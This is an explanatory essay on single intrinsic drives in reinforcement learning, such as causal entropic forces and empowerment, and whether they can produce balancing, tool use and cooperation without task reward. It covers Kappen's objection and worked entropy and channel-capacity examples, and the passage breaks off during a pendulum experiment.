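# Can a single intrinsic drive produce balancing, tool use and cooperation without task-specific reward?

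## The claim that one drive is enough

A cart runs on a short straight track, with a pole attached to its top by a free hinge. No motor turns the hinge, so the only way to keep the pole up is to push the cart back and forth. Engineers have tested control methods on this problem for decades, and it is a common first exercise in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

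In the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a standard software version of the pole-balancing task, a program pushes a cart left or right at each step. It receives the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The run ends when the pole tips more than 12 degrees from vertical, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed. Each step earns one point, so a program that scores 500 has kept the pole up for the whole run. An optional setting gives no points during the run and subtracts one at failure. Under both settings, the score is a task-specific reward, because a person has decided beforehand what counts as success and attached a score to it.

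Several research groups have tried to do without task-specific reward. They give the agent (the program that chooses the actions) a single intrinsic drive, a quantity computed from the agent's own actions, observations and predictions and defined without reference to any task. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, simulated a cart that swung a hanging pole upright and held it there, under a drive towards states with many possible futures. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, also balanced a pole on a cart, using empowerment, a drive towards states where the agent's actions have the most influence on what follows. These groups hope that the same formula would also produce sensible behaviour in a different body and environment.

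In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) define an extrinsic reward as a fixed function of the state and the action. For example, an agent rewarded for keeping a pole upright gets the same point however much it has learned. They define an intrinsic reward as one that depends on how the agent currently behaves, or on the probabilities with which the world responds, so it can change as the agent learns.

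### Three strengths of the claim

"One drive is enough" can mean three rather different things.

The mildest version of the claim is that an agent with one drive and no task reward behaves in more varied and interesting ways than sitting still or twitching at random. A simulation can establish this for the world it simulates, and most of the famous demonstrations are simulations of this kind.

A stronger claim is that what the agent does under the drive helps with tasks set later. Testing this requires comparing performance on those tasks with and without the drive. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, state a version of the claim as a hypothesis. They concede that it fails when the state a person wants gives the agent little influence, because an agent that maximises its influence will not go there.

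Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared 24 drives and found that none was best everywhere. Each agent built an internal model of its surroundings from the experience its drive led it to collect, and the researchers measured how useful that model was for new tasks. On 25 simulated body-control tasks, many drives did as well as training on the task reward itself. Craftax, a gathering and crafting game seen through images, was much harder. The best drive there reached 51% of the task-trained score before any practice on the task, and many drives that had beaten random exploration in body control gave no benefit.

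Some drives helped a lot in Craftax. After 500,000 steps of training on the game's own score, an agent that started with the model built under the Never Give Up drive scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from nothing. But Never Give Up multiplies two measures of novelty, one for the current run and one for the agent's whole life, so it is not quite a single drive.

The strongest claim is that such a drive explains the intelligence of animals or people. Wissner-Gross (2013) put it most boldly in *A new equation for intelligence*, a talk to a general audience, saying that tool use, walking upright and social cooperation "all follow from a single equation", as transcribed in Amara's *Intelligence -- what is it?*. The physics paper is more guarded and offers a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour. Salge and colleagues split the biological claim into two parts.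 The first is that animals without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and the second is that evolution tends to increase empowerment. They wrote that the work up to then had not settled either.

Evidence for this claim has to come from animals. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, trained agents in a simulated fruit-fly body under 20 different drives. They compared the results with recordings of nine real flies, which walked in the dark on a ball with their heads held still. Nine of the 20 drives produced no turns or turns in only one direction, whereas real flies turn both ways.

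The best match was DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need"), a drive that trains an agent to learn skills with distinguishable outcomes. A simple classifier predicted the direction of a turn with 82% accuracy from the agent's internal activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier. The corresponding figure for a region of the fly's brain was 66.5%. Prediction from the preceding movement alone was 75% accurate for the agent and 60.5% for the fly. The agent was more predictable than the fly by both methods, but the ratio between the two accuracies was about 1.1 for each. DIAYN also reproduced much of the variation among individual flies in their preference for left or right. This is evidence for one drive over others, but it is narrow because the researchers supplied seven ready-made movements, such as "hard left" and "groom", and the agent only had to choose among them.

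Evidence for the claim at one strength doesn't establish it at the next. In the Craftax results, some drives kept an agent exploring without making it any better at what came later. Seeing an agent balance a pole also isn't enough to identify its drive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran a comparison agent that earned one point for every step in which it had not yet failed, and it held the pole closer to vertical than the agent with the intrinsic drive did. Evidence can also favor a drive on one of the two strong claims but not the other. DIAYN fits the flies best, but it belongs to a family of drives that did badly when Keller and colleagues asked their agents to transfer to new tasks from camera images.

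### The parts of the set-up

Five terms recur in all of these experiments, and the cart and pole can illustrate each.

A **policy** is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. Pushing towards the side the pole leans is a crude policy that soon overshoots. A policy may also involve chance, such as pushing left seven times in ten.

A **dynamics model** describes how the world responds to an action. For the cart and pole, it takes the current four numbers and an action, such as a push to the left, and predicts the four numbers a moment later. Two equations from ordinary mechanics are enough to calculate this. A programmer can type in the equations, or the agent can estimate the response from experience.

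The **horizon** is how far into the future the drive's calculation extends. Wissner-Gross and Freer found that theirs had to exceed the time the pole would take to swing through a semicircle under gravity. With a shorter horizon, the calculation cannot account for what an upright pole makes possible. However, a long manoeuvre does not always need a long horizon. Tiomkin and colleagues used a horizon of half a second for a pendulum on a fixed pivot, and their controller swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds before the pendulum reached the top, because each small gain in influence led to the next.

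The **sensed variables** are the parts of the world over which the designer computes the drive. If the drive covered only the cart's position, the pole would matter only through the force it exerts on the cart, and the agent would have much less reason to hold it up.

An **absorbing state** is one that the agent cannot leave. Death in a simulated world is the usual example, and on the cart a programmer can create one with a rule that ends the run when the pole falls. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues placed theirs at 36 degrees from vertical and at the ends of the track. An agent driven towards future variety avoids such states because nothing more can happen in them, so the rule partly replaces the missing reward. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the apparently purposeful behaviour of such agents depends on a survival constraint built into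 the set-up. The objection is weaker against Wissner-Gross and Freer or Tiomkin and colleagues, because their poles began by hanging straight down and a fallen pole did not end the run.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Most of the drives come from information theory, and three quantities are enough to read their formulas.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

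H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since most of the time the guess "heads" is right, and a coin with two heads has none. Some authors use natural logarithms instead, in which case the fair coin comes to 0.69 natural units.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. It is the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains once X is known:

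I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

If a lamp is wired to an "on" button and an "off" button, and somebody presses each half the time, the lamp is on half the time and its entropy is 1 bit. Knowing which button was pressed last removes all uncertainty about the lamp, so the mutual information between the last button pressed and the lamp's state is also 1 bit. If a fair coin controls the lamp instead, its entropy is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is zero because knowing the last button pressed no longer helps predict the lamp's state.

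Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any pattern of button presses could achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

Capacity is the maximum over all the ways the person could press the switch, with the wiring held fixed. It therefore describes what the person could do with the switch, regardless of what they actually do.

| Switch | Presses | Entropy of the lamp | Mutual information | Channel capacity |
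|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Half "on", half "off" | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Works | "On" nine times in ten | 0.47 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Does the opposite one time in ten | Half and half | 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Wire cut, coin controls the lamp | Half and half | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cut wire shows why it matters which quantity an agent maximizes. An agent that maximizes the lamp's variety does as well with the coin as with the working switch, while one that maximizes its influence over the lamp gains nothing from the coin. Tiomkin and colleagues make the same point about empowerment, the channel capacity from actions to later states. Empowerment measures the variety that the agent can bring about deliberately and excludes variety that comes from noise.

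### Three families of drive

Some drives keep options open by leading the agent towards states from which it can still reach many futures or produce many effects through its actions. Others make the future predictable by leading it towards situations it can forecast or has met before. A third kind, usually called curiosity, rewards the agent for observations that its model predicted badly.

Drives for predictability and curiosity favor nearly opposite behavior. Curiosity would lead an untrained agent to knock the pole on its cart about until the results stopped being surprising, whereas a drive for predictability could be satisfied by leaving the pole hanging still. Salge and colleagues note that agents driven by predictability tend to settle in stable, dull surroundings. One remedy is to use predictive information, the mutual information between the agent's past and future sensory input.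 A motionless pole scores zero because input that never varies carries no information.

Empowerment, the drive to keep options open, differs from seeking either novelty or information. Salge and colleagues point out that an agent driven by empowerment has no incentive to leave a place it barely knows, as long as it has plenty of influence there. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) likewise treats novelty, information gain and empowerment as separate motives, and defines empowerment without reference to uncertainty or to how often the agent has visited a state.

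Researchers disagree about how fundamentally these drives differ. Kiefer presents empowerment, maximum occupancy (a drive for varied future actions and states) and active inference as versions of one principle, the maximisation of entropy under constraints. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes the theoretical relation between empowerment and the drives that improve a model of the world as unclear. Keller and colleagues sort drives into curiosity, entropy and competency, which leaves out drives towards predictability. For now, it seems safest to treat each success as support only for the drive that produced it.

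### Planning and learning

Some of the best-known demonstrations involve no learning. The controller of Tiomkin and colleagues plans using known equations of motion. At each moment it calculates which permitted push would lead to the state of highest empowerment, applies that push, and repeats the calculation. It does not improve with practice. Wissner-Gross and Freer also calculated their force from the known mechanics of each simulated system, and mentioned learned models only as something future agents might use.

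Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues computed the best policy numerically from known dynamics for their small worlds, including the cart and pole. That calculation was infeasible for a simulated four-legged robot, so they trained a neural network by trial and error with the task reward set to zero.

A planning result shows that the drive favours balancing when the agent has a correct model of the world. It doesn't show whether an agent without such a model would discover this. An agent that learns from its own experience must at first estimate the drive using a poor model, so it may pursue options that don't exist or never find real ones. Tiomkin and colleagues reply that their method needs only the dynamics near the current state, which an agent could estimate from data, perhaps with a neural network. That is plausible for a pendulum, where a few seconds of swinging reveal most of the dynamics. But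 in Craftax an agent must first discover that certain materials combine into a pickaxe, which it can't learn from the dynamics near its current state, however detailed.

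## Causal entropic forces in four simulated puzzles

In April 2013 Alexander Wissner-Gross, a physicist at Harvard and MIT, and Cameron Freer, a mathematician at the University of Hawaii, published *Causal Entropic Forces* in *Physical Review Letters*. They took a standard idea from the physics of heat, extended it into the future, and applied it to four small simulated worlds. In two of those worlds, discs behaved in ways that the authors compared to tool use and social cooperation in animals. One objection to the paper, which apparently still has no published reply, is that the force in its equations should be zero.

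### Entropy over whole futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back mostly because its long molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, and random jostling keeps returning them to the crumpled ones. Physicists call this an entropic force and write it as

F = T ∇S

where S is the entropy of the arrangements, T is the temperature, and ∇S points in the direction in which the entropy rises fastest.

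That entropy covers the arrangements a system could have at one moment. Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced arrangements with paths. A path is everything the system does between now and the horizon τ, including every position and momentum along the way. If Pr(x(t)|x(0)) is the probability of the path x(t) from the present state x(0), the causal path entropy of that state is

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

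This is the ordinary entropy formula with an integral over all possible paths in place of a sum over outcomes. X stands for the present state, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which only converts the answer into physical units. The causal entropic force then pushes the system towards states with higher path entropy:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at the present state X₀

The force has two free parameters, the horizon and the "causal path temperature" T_c. The strength of the force is proportional to T_c.

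The paper lists three cases in which the force vanishes. When the dynamics are the same at every position, no direction leads to more possible futures than another. When the time horizon is zero, there is no time for futures to diverge. And when the system and its surroundings are deterministic, only one path is possible, so the entropy is zero everywhere.

The last case means that the simulated worlds need some randomness. The authors supplied it with a heat bath, which gives the moving parts a fresh random shove at short, regular intervals. From this they derived a working formula for the force on each part j:

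F_j = −(2T_c/T_r) ∫ f_j(0) Pr(x(t)|x(0)) ln Pr(x(t)|x(0)) Dx(t)

Here T_r is the temperature of the bath and f_j(0) is the first random force on the path. In practice, a program can simulate many random futures from the present state and record the first force in each. It then averages those forces, giving more weight to the ones that lead to a greater diversity of paths, and pushes the system in the resulting direction.

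### A walker on five cells

A toy example illustrates the calculation. A walker on a row of five cells makes two moves. For each move, it chooses with equal probability between left, stay and right if it is in one of the three inner cells, or between staying and moving inward if it is at an end.

From the middle cell the walker has three choices, and wherever it goes it has three again. That makes nine equally likely paths, with an entropy of ln 9 = 2.20 natural units, or nats. From the left end it can only stay or step right. If it stays it has two choices again, and if it steps right it has three. That makes five paths, two with probability 1/4 and three with probability 1/6:

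2 × ¼ ln 4 + 3 × ⅙ ln 6 = 0.69 + 0.90 = 1.59 nats

The second cell has an entropy of 2.06. Entropy therefore rises by 0.47 from the end to the second cell and by another 0.14 from there to the middle, so the force pushes the walker inward, most strongly near the end.

The push towards the middle depends on the horizon, even here. With a horizon of one step, the second cell and the middle cell both offer three moves and score ln 3 = 1.10. Nothing then pushes a walker in the second cell towards the middle, because the limited choice of moves at the end lies beyond its horizon.

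If we join the two ends of the row into a ring, every cell has three available moves at every step. All five cells then score 2.20, which is the first of the three cases in which the push vanishes.

### The four simulations

In the simplest simulation, the causal entropic force pushed a particle in a two-dimensional box to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. Under ordinary diffusion, the particle's average position also drifts towards the centre, but its most likely position stays where it started.

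The next puzzle was a cart and pole, with the force acting only on the cart. Once the pole was upright, it swayed slightly, which the paper compares to a person standing still. The paper's informal explanation is that the cart can move an upright pole to any other angle using little energy. Whirling the pole round would also take it through every angle, but always in the same direction, which leaves fewer possible angular momenta.

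The third simulation was modeled on tests in which chimpanzees and crows use one object to get at another. A large disc represented the animal. One small disc lay outside a tube that was too narrow for the large disc, and another was fixed inside the tube. Under the force, the large disc knocked the loose disc into the tube, where it hit the fixed disc and released it. The large disc could then push the freed disc around directly, in what the authors call "a sort of 'play'".

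The fourth puzzle was based on tests of cooperation in chimpanzees, rooks and elephants, in which two animals must pull both ends of a rope to bring an object within reach. Two discs sat in separate compartments, each with a lightweight handle. A string connected the handles and ran around a movable bar that carried a target object. The designers chose the masses and drag so that pulling together moved the bar much more strongly than pulling alone or out of step. They also started the discs at different positions, so that a disc that pushed too early could pull the string away from the other. A separate causal entropic force acted on each disc. The discs lined up, pushed down on both handles together, brought the target to their compartments, and then knocked it about.

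Wissner-Gross and Freer found non-trivial behaviour in all four systems when two conditions were met. First, the horizon must be longer than the system's natural time scale, as with the minimum horizon for the pole. Second, the energy scale of the force, k_B T_c, must exceed that of the system's own dynamics. For the cart and pole, this means more than the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. The energy condition makes the demonstration a little less impressive because, as Tiomkin and colleagues point out, an agent with unlimited power can force a controllable system into any state. They therefore restricted their own agents to weak pushes.

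The disc simulations, like the cart simulation, involved no learning. The path entropy was calculated from known mechanics and covered every moving part, including those the force didn't act on. In the tube puzzle, the calculation therefore already took into account that hitting the loose disc into the tube would free the other one, whereas a crow has to discover this.

The paper illustrates each puzzle with a successful run but gives no success rates in its main text. Those rates matter more for the discs than for the pole, because a disc wandering at random might occasionally hit another disc into a tube, while a cart moving at random will hardly ever swing a pole up and hold it there. The control experiments are in the supplementary material.

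### Kappen's objection

In the same year, Hilbert Kappen of Radboud University in Nijmegen argued in *Comment* (Kappen, 2013) that the path entropy in all four examples is the same from every starting state. If so, the entropy has no gradient and the force is zero.

His argument starts by dividing time into steps. At each step the system moves according to its ordinary mechanics and receives a random shove. The probability of a whole path is the probability of the first step multiplied by that of the second, and so on. Because entropy uses the logarithm of the probability, the product becomes a sum:

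S(x₀) = s₀(x₀) + Σₜ ∫ q(xₜ|x₀) sₜ(xₜ) dxₜ

Here sₜ(xₜ) is the uncertainty about the next state when the current state is xₜ, and q(xₜ|x₀) is the probability of reaching xₜ from the starting state x₀. The total is the uncertainty of the first step plus the average uncertainty of each later step.

The shoves follow a bell curve, whose entropy depends on its width but not its centre. For one variable with variance σ², the entropy is ½ ln(2πeσ²), or 1.42 nats when the variance is 1. If the noise is equally strong everywhere, each step adds 1.42 nats, so a hundred steps add 142 whether the particle starts in the centre of the box or in a corner.

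Path entropy adds up the new uncertainty at each step, so the instability of an upright pole doesn't affect the total. A tiny shove to an upright pole makes a large difference later, but the growth of that shove adds no new uncertainty. Once the pole's present position and speed are known, its next step is exactly as uncertain as that of a hanging pole.

The paper's own derivation fits Kappen's assumption. Wissner-Gross and Freer treat the position after one interval as following a bell curve with variance k_B T_r ε²/(4m_j), where ε is the length of the interval and m_j is the mass. This variance does not depend on the system's position. Their working formula also gives zero force. Equal pushes to the left and right are equally likely, and under uniform noise the average diversity of what follows is the same after both, so they cancel.

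The objection fails for the five-cell walker only because the walker's randomness depends on its position, with three possible moves in the middle but two at the end. If it instead received the same three random shoves everywhere, bounced and stayed in its cell when shoved into a wall, and had each bounce recorded in its path, then every cell would have nine equally likely two-step paths and score 2.20, as on the ring.

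Kappen considered several ways the force might survive. One is that the walls absorb any particle that touches them. If shoves into the wall remove the five-cell walker, only five of its nine paths from an end survive, and the entropy there falls to 1.22. Parts of the paper suggest this reading, since its diagram shows a force pointing away from an excluded region and its derivation assigns zero probability to paths that run outside the allowed region. However, a particle that bounces also stays inside the allowed region, and Kappen notes that the paper explicitly describes its wall collisions as elastic. The derivation also drops a term that is zero only if the path probabilities always add up to one, which they wouldn't if particles disappeared. Absorbing walls would also do little to explain the pole, which can swing all the way round without hitting anything.

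Kappen treats a bounce off an elastic wall as the mirror image of a path that would have gone straight through, with no effect on the entropy. This works if the path includes momentum, because a particle that has just bounced is moving the opposite way from one that never reached the wall. If the path recorded only positions, some futures would become indistinguishable and the entropy would fall near the wall, to 1.43 at the end of the five-cell row. The paper's definition includes momentum, which supports Kappen's treatment.

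The sum above can also fail if there are hidden variables, because when a path records only part of a system, the next step can depend on things outside the record. Kappen allowed that this might account for the tool and string puzzles, though not for the box or the pole. "Causal Entropic Forces" makes this explanation unlikely even for the tool and string puzzles, because it writes the path probability as a chain in which each state depends only on the one before, and it measures diversity over all of the system's moving parts.

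Kappen also considered the limit where the time steps shrink to zero. The path entropy then diverges, so a usable theory has to measure the paths relative to some reference motion. This relative entropy does depend on the starting state and could produce a force. But "Causal Entropic Forces" doesn't specify a reference motion, and its random forces come at finite intervals, so the step-by-step argument applies to it directly.

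Judging by the stated equations, Kappen seems to be right about the box and the pole, and probably about the other two puzzles. Whatever pushed the cart was probably not the quantity in those equations, though this doesn't mean that the simulations were faked or that the pole failed to balance. Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply.

### What the working versions compute

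Later work using the idea offers a clue to what may have happened. In *Intelligence of agents produces a structural phase transition in collective behaviour*, Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2017) applied the force to crowds of up to 800 simulated agents, which formed chains and then cell-like patterns as the sampled futures grew longer. In their method section, they define the "volume" of a path as the inverse of its probability, up to a constant, then approximate it by the spread of the path's positions around their average.

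Approximating path entropy by spread changes the drive. Under uniform noise, a path that wanders across open space and one that keeps bumping into a neighbour can be equally probable, so path entropy doesn't favour either. The open path scores higher on spread, so the agent moves away from the crowd. Kappen's proof doesn't apply to a force based on spread.

The same thing happens on the five cells if the drive looks only at where the walker ends up:

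| World and measure, over two steps | From the middle | From an end |
|---|---|---|
| Row, walker picks among open moves, entropy of paths | 2.20 nats | 1.59 nats |
| Ring, entropy of paths | 2.20 | 2.20 (no ends) |
| Row, same shoves everywhere, bounces recorded, entropy of paths | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Row, same shoves everywhere, walls remove the walker, entropy of paths | 2.20 | 1.22 |
| Row, same shoves everywhere, bounces, entropy of the final cell only | 1.52 | 0.94 |

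The last row has the same uniform noise and bouncing walls as the third, but the inward push is back. This also matches the original paper's informal explanations, which are all about how many different positions and momenta the system could reach. The original simulations may have used an estimate that responded to spread, although the paper's main text doesn't describe one.

Attempts to reproduce the particle in a box support the same conclusion, but only weakly. In 2017, a programmer with the username dyth began an open-source reimplementation of Wissner-Gross and Freer's experiment. The program generates random walks from the particle's present position, estimates the density of their end points, and moves the particle towards the densest area. According to its documentation, the program cannot reliably reproduce the result, and it pushes the particle in the opposite direction to the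 one expected. An anonymous web page, *Notes On Entropic Forcing*, describes a repaired version with the sign reversed, so that the particle moves away from the areas where end points are densest. The particle ends up near the centre of the box and stays there. Both versions use end points instead of whole paths, so neither tests the published formula.

Tiomkin and colleagues repair the method more carefully by defining a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing, which keeps only the future variety that the agent's first action can control and discards the variety that comes from noise. This quantity is a form of mutual information, so it depends on how strongly the future responds to an action, which does vary from state to state. The kicked version raised the pendulum in about 10 seconds, compared with about 13 for ordinary empowerment, and then held it upright. A method close to the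 original idea can therefore balance a pole, but it does so by measuring the agent's influence on the future.

Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, reward instability directly. Their drive measures how quickly small disturbances would grow if the agent's actions didn't respond to them. It leads agents to states that are unstable but still controllable, and in one demonstration a simulated humanoid got itself upright and stayed there. In Kappen's analysis, the growth of disturbances drops out of the sum.

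A drive of this type can work as intended and still fail at a task. *AutonomousAgents*, a small software project by Fishberg, Wong and Huver, uses a simplified version to steer through mazes and play checkers. At each junction in a maze, the program samples random continuations after a left and a right turn and takes the turn with more acceptable outcomes. In checkers, neither player tries to win, because a win ends the game and leaves no possible futures. The suggested remedy is to redefine "entropy" so that winning gets a large positive value, but that would be a task-specific reward.

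Nobody seems to have published an independent reproduction of the tube or string puzzle results, which are the basis for the claims about tool use and cooperation.

### Who had the idea first

In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Enrique Canessa (2013) raised a different complaint, arguing that the main relations had already appeared in his 2004 paper. He set the two groups of equations side by side, and they do look alike. Both obtain a force from how an entropy changes with position, and both end with an average of forces weighted by −p ln p.

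But the resemblance is mostly in the algebra. Canessa assigns probabilities to the states of a body of non-interacting particles, whereas Wissner-Gross and Freer assign them to paths that extend to a time horizon. Forces from entropy gradients were standard physics before either paper, and the 2013 paper begins with the textbook formula and credits earlier work for path entropy. What it adds is a link between each group of paths and the present state, so that the entropy can act as a force on that state. Canessa didn't dispute the simulations and wrote that the approach "may beautifully induce sophisticated behaviors".

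The empowerment researchers had a stronger claim, because they had been working on agents that keep their options open since 2005. In the LessWrong discussion *Causal Entropic Forces*, a member of that research community called empowerment "an essentially identical concept" and welcomed the newcomers. Given Kappen's analysis, "essentially identical" is too strong, because empowerment excludes variety that comes from noise and path entropy doesn't. But the two ideas share a motivation, and empowerment avoids the problem Kappen found.

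### A theory of intelligence?

Much of the public dispute concerned what the authors said outside the paper, where Wissner-Gross was far bolder. In Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), he called the work "a grand unified theory of intelligence", while granting that this might sound impossibly ambitious. He also said that their software, Entropica, determines its own objective, unlike essentially any other artificial intelligence. Given the earlier work on empowerment, that contrast was already false in 2013. A company he had founded was looking into uses in robotics, economics and defence.

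Wissner-Gross also connected the idea to cosmology. Some physicists had used entropy production as a proxy for the presence of intelligent observers when predicting the constants of nature. He told Gizmodo that the universe might therefore contain a hint about how to build intelligence. The four simulations of discs and poles don't seem to support or undermine this claim.

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Ernest Davis attacked the work in The New Yorker. Philip Ball, a science writer, at first protested at their criticism but then partly changed his mind. In *Stuck in the middle again*, Ball (2013) reports that one of their main objections was that the physics is made up, since real particles don't behave as though they looked ahead. Davis also thought the paper hardly belonged in a physics journal.

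Ball defended the paper on this point. He argued that physicists often ask what would happen if a system followed some invented rule, and that doing so helps them find out which features of a system matter. He also thought this rule was well motivated, because physicists already calculate the motion of light by summing over possible paths. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it doesn't address Kappen's objection that a world governed by the rule as written would show none of the reported behaviour.

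Ball was much less happy with a promotional video for Entropica, which he described as a start-up. The video claimed that the system could "earn money trading stocks, without being told to do so", and showed it commanding a fleet of ships. Ball asked whether Entropica had actually made money or only done reasonably well in a simple market simulation, and he found no evidence in the video to settle the question. The paper contains no trading experiment, only a remark that causal entropy might suggest a physical definition of wealth. A drive to keep options open could plausibly protect an account balance in a simulated market where going broke ends the game, but making a profit in a real market also requires an ability to predict prices, which no drive supplies.

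Davis attributed part of the disagreement to differences between fields, in a comment that Ball quotes with approval. In Davis's view, physicists may be impressed by a compact equation whose results look like an elementary form of intelligence. Psychologists and AI researchers care about explanatory or computational power and very little about compactness, and useful theories and programs in their fields are seldom compact.

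Simon DeDeo of the Santa Fe Institute told Inside Science that the paper was provocative and an honest attempt at big questions. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, wanted to understand the mechanism better and had some reservations, which he thought might come from differences in jargon. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013), a summary of BBC coverage, called the models descriptive rather than explanatory and noted that they give no evidence that such a force exists.

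One commenter in the LessWrong discussion argued that the researchers ran the tool-use simulation, saw where the discs ended up, and then labelled them "hand", "tool" and "food" to make the outcome look purposeful. This is a bit unfair, because the puzzle copied existing animal tests and the discs' roles were part of its design. But the simulation leaves out most of what makes those tests interesting, since the large disc had only one loose object to hit and a correct model of what would follow. A test of tool use would at least offer the disc several objects, only some of which fit the tube, and count how often it chose a useful one.

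## Empowerment and balancing without a balancing reward

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005, eight years before causal entropic forces. They wanted to measure how much an agent can influence what it will later sense, whatever its body or surroundings. According to Salge and colleagues, the three researchers' examples included money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. Simulated agents driven by empowerment have since swung up and balanced poles, ridden a bicycle and held a handstand.

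### Counting the outcomes an agent can choose

As *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) sets it out, the original definition concerns a sequence of n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and the observation that directly follows the last one. If the agent senses the whole state, its empowerment in state s is the channel capacity from the actions to the final state Sₙ:

E(s) = max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ ; Sₙ | s)

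The agent uses these sequences only to measure what it could do from s, without carrying them out. To act, it takes the single step that leads to the state with the highest empowerment.

The mutual information is H(Sₙ) − H(Sₙ|A). In a deterministic world, the second term is zero because the actions determine the outcome. The first term is largest when all reachable states are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states.

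In an empty room of five cells by five, an agent can move one cell north, south, east or west at each step, or stay put. In two steps from the centre it can reach 13 cells, so its empowerment there is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. From a corner it can reach only 6, which gives 2.58 bits. An agent that moves to increase its empowerment therefore walks to the middle of the room, without any reward for being there.

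The maximum in the formula matters even in this room. Of the 25 two-step sequences, five end where the agent started and only one ends two cells to the north. An agent that picked sequences evenly would get 3.54 bits of mutual information instead of the maximum of 3.70. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives a more extreme case with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. Picking evenly gives only about 0.08 bits, as if the agent had almost no choice. The channel capacity is 1 bit because the agent has two distinct options.

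### Why noise does not count

If a television in one corner of the room shows one of eight random pictures at each step, every step the agent spends watching adds 3 bits to the path entropy, the quantity in Wissner-Gross and Freer's equations. This noise depends on where the agent is, so Kappen's cancellation doesn't apply, and an agent maximising path entropy would favour the corner. The television adds nothing to empowerment, because no action changes the picture. Tiomkin and colleagues use a similar television example.

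Noise that interferes with the agent's own movements lowers empowerment. Suppose the agent makes one of its five moves at random, instead of the one it chose, one time in five. The entropy of the outcome of any chosen move rises from zero to 0.95 bits, so one-step empowerment at the centre falls from 2.32 bits to 1.37.

### Calculating it

For small worlds, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for finding channel capacity. It starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. For each sequence a, it then measures how far the outcomes of a differ from the average outcome over all sequences:

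d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) ln [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ]

Next it multiplies the probability of each sequence by exp d(a), rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats. This shifts probability from redundant sequences to those with distinctive outcomes. The average of d(a) rises towards the empowerment.

In the empty room, the algorithm needs only one pass. The sequence "north, north" is the only one of the 25 that ends at its cell, so the algorithm multiplies its probability by 25. Five sequences end at the starting cell, so it multiplies the probability of each by only 5. After rescaling, all 13 cells are equally likely and the estimate is exact, at 3.70 bits. With noise, the algorithm needs many passes.

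The number of sequences quickly becomes a problem as steps are added. With five actions, there are 125 possible sequences over three steps and nearly ten million over ten, and the work in each pass grows with the square of the number of sequences.

Another difficulty in continuous worlds is that two different pushes on a pendulum almost never lead to exactly the same angle. If the physics is deterministic, every sequence of pushes has its own outcome, so every state gets the maximum score. Jung and colleagues add a little random noise to the simulated motion, so that outcomes that differ by less than the noise no longer count as different.

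Tiomkin and colleagues avoid listing sequences altogether, by assuming that the pushes and the noise are small. They first compute where the system would go with no push, and then how much a small push at each moment would shift the later states. These shifts form a sensitivity matrix, which splits into independent ways of influencing the future, each with a gain ρᵢ. If P is the total power available for pushing, empowerment becomes

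C = max Σ ½ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), with σᵢ ≥ 0 and Σσᵢ = P

where σᵢ is the share of power spent on the i-th way. The best division comes from a procedure called water-filling, which spends power on the strongest way first and moves on to weaker ones only when the returns diminish. With gains of 4 and 1 and a total power of 0.5, all of it goes to the stronger way, for 0.55 nats. With a power of 2, the split is 1.375 to 0.625, for 1.18 nats.

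This greatly reduces the computation. Tiomkin and colleagues divided their half-second horizon into 500 steps, so even with two possible pushes per step, Blahut–Arimoto would have had to consider 2⁵⁰⁰ sequences. However, the result holds only for weak pushes, although the method still follows the pendulum's full nonlinear motion from state to state.

### A pendulum, a bicycle and a handstand

Jung and colleagues tested the drive on three simulated machines, at first giving the agent the correct equations of motion.

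The pendulum was a one-metre rod with a one-kilogram mass and a motor at the pivot. Holding it horizontal would take 9.8 newton-metres of torque, and the motor could supply only 5, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to raise it. The agent chose among five torques and looked ahead three steps of 0.2 seconds each. It swung the pendulum upright and kept it there for the rest of a 20-second run. Its path was nearly the same as the one the researchers calculated for an agent designed to reach the top as fast as possible.

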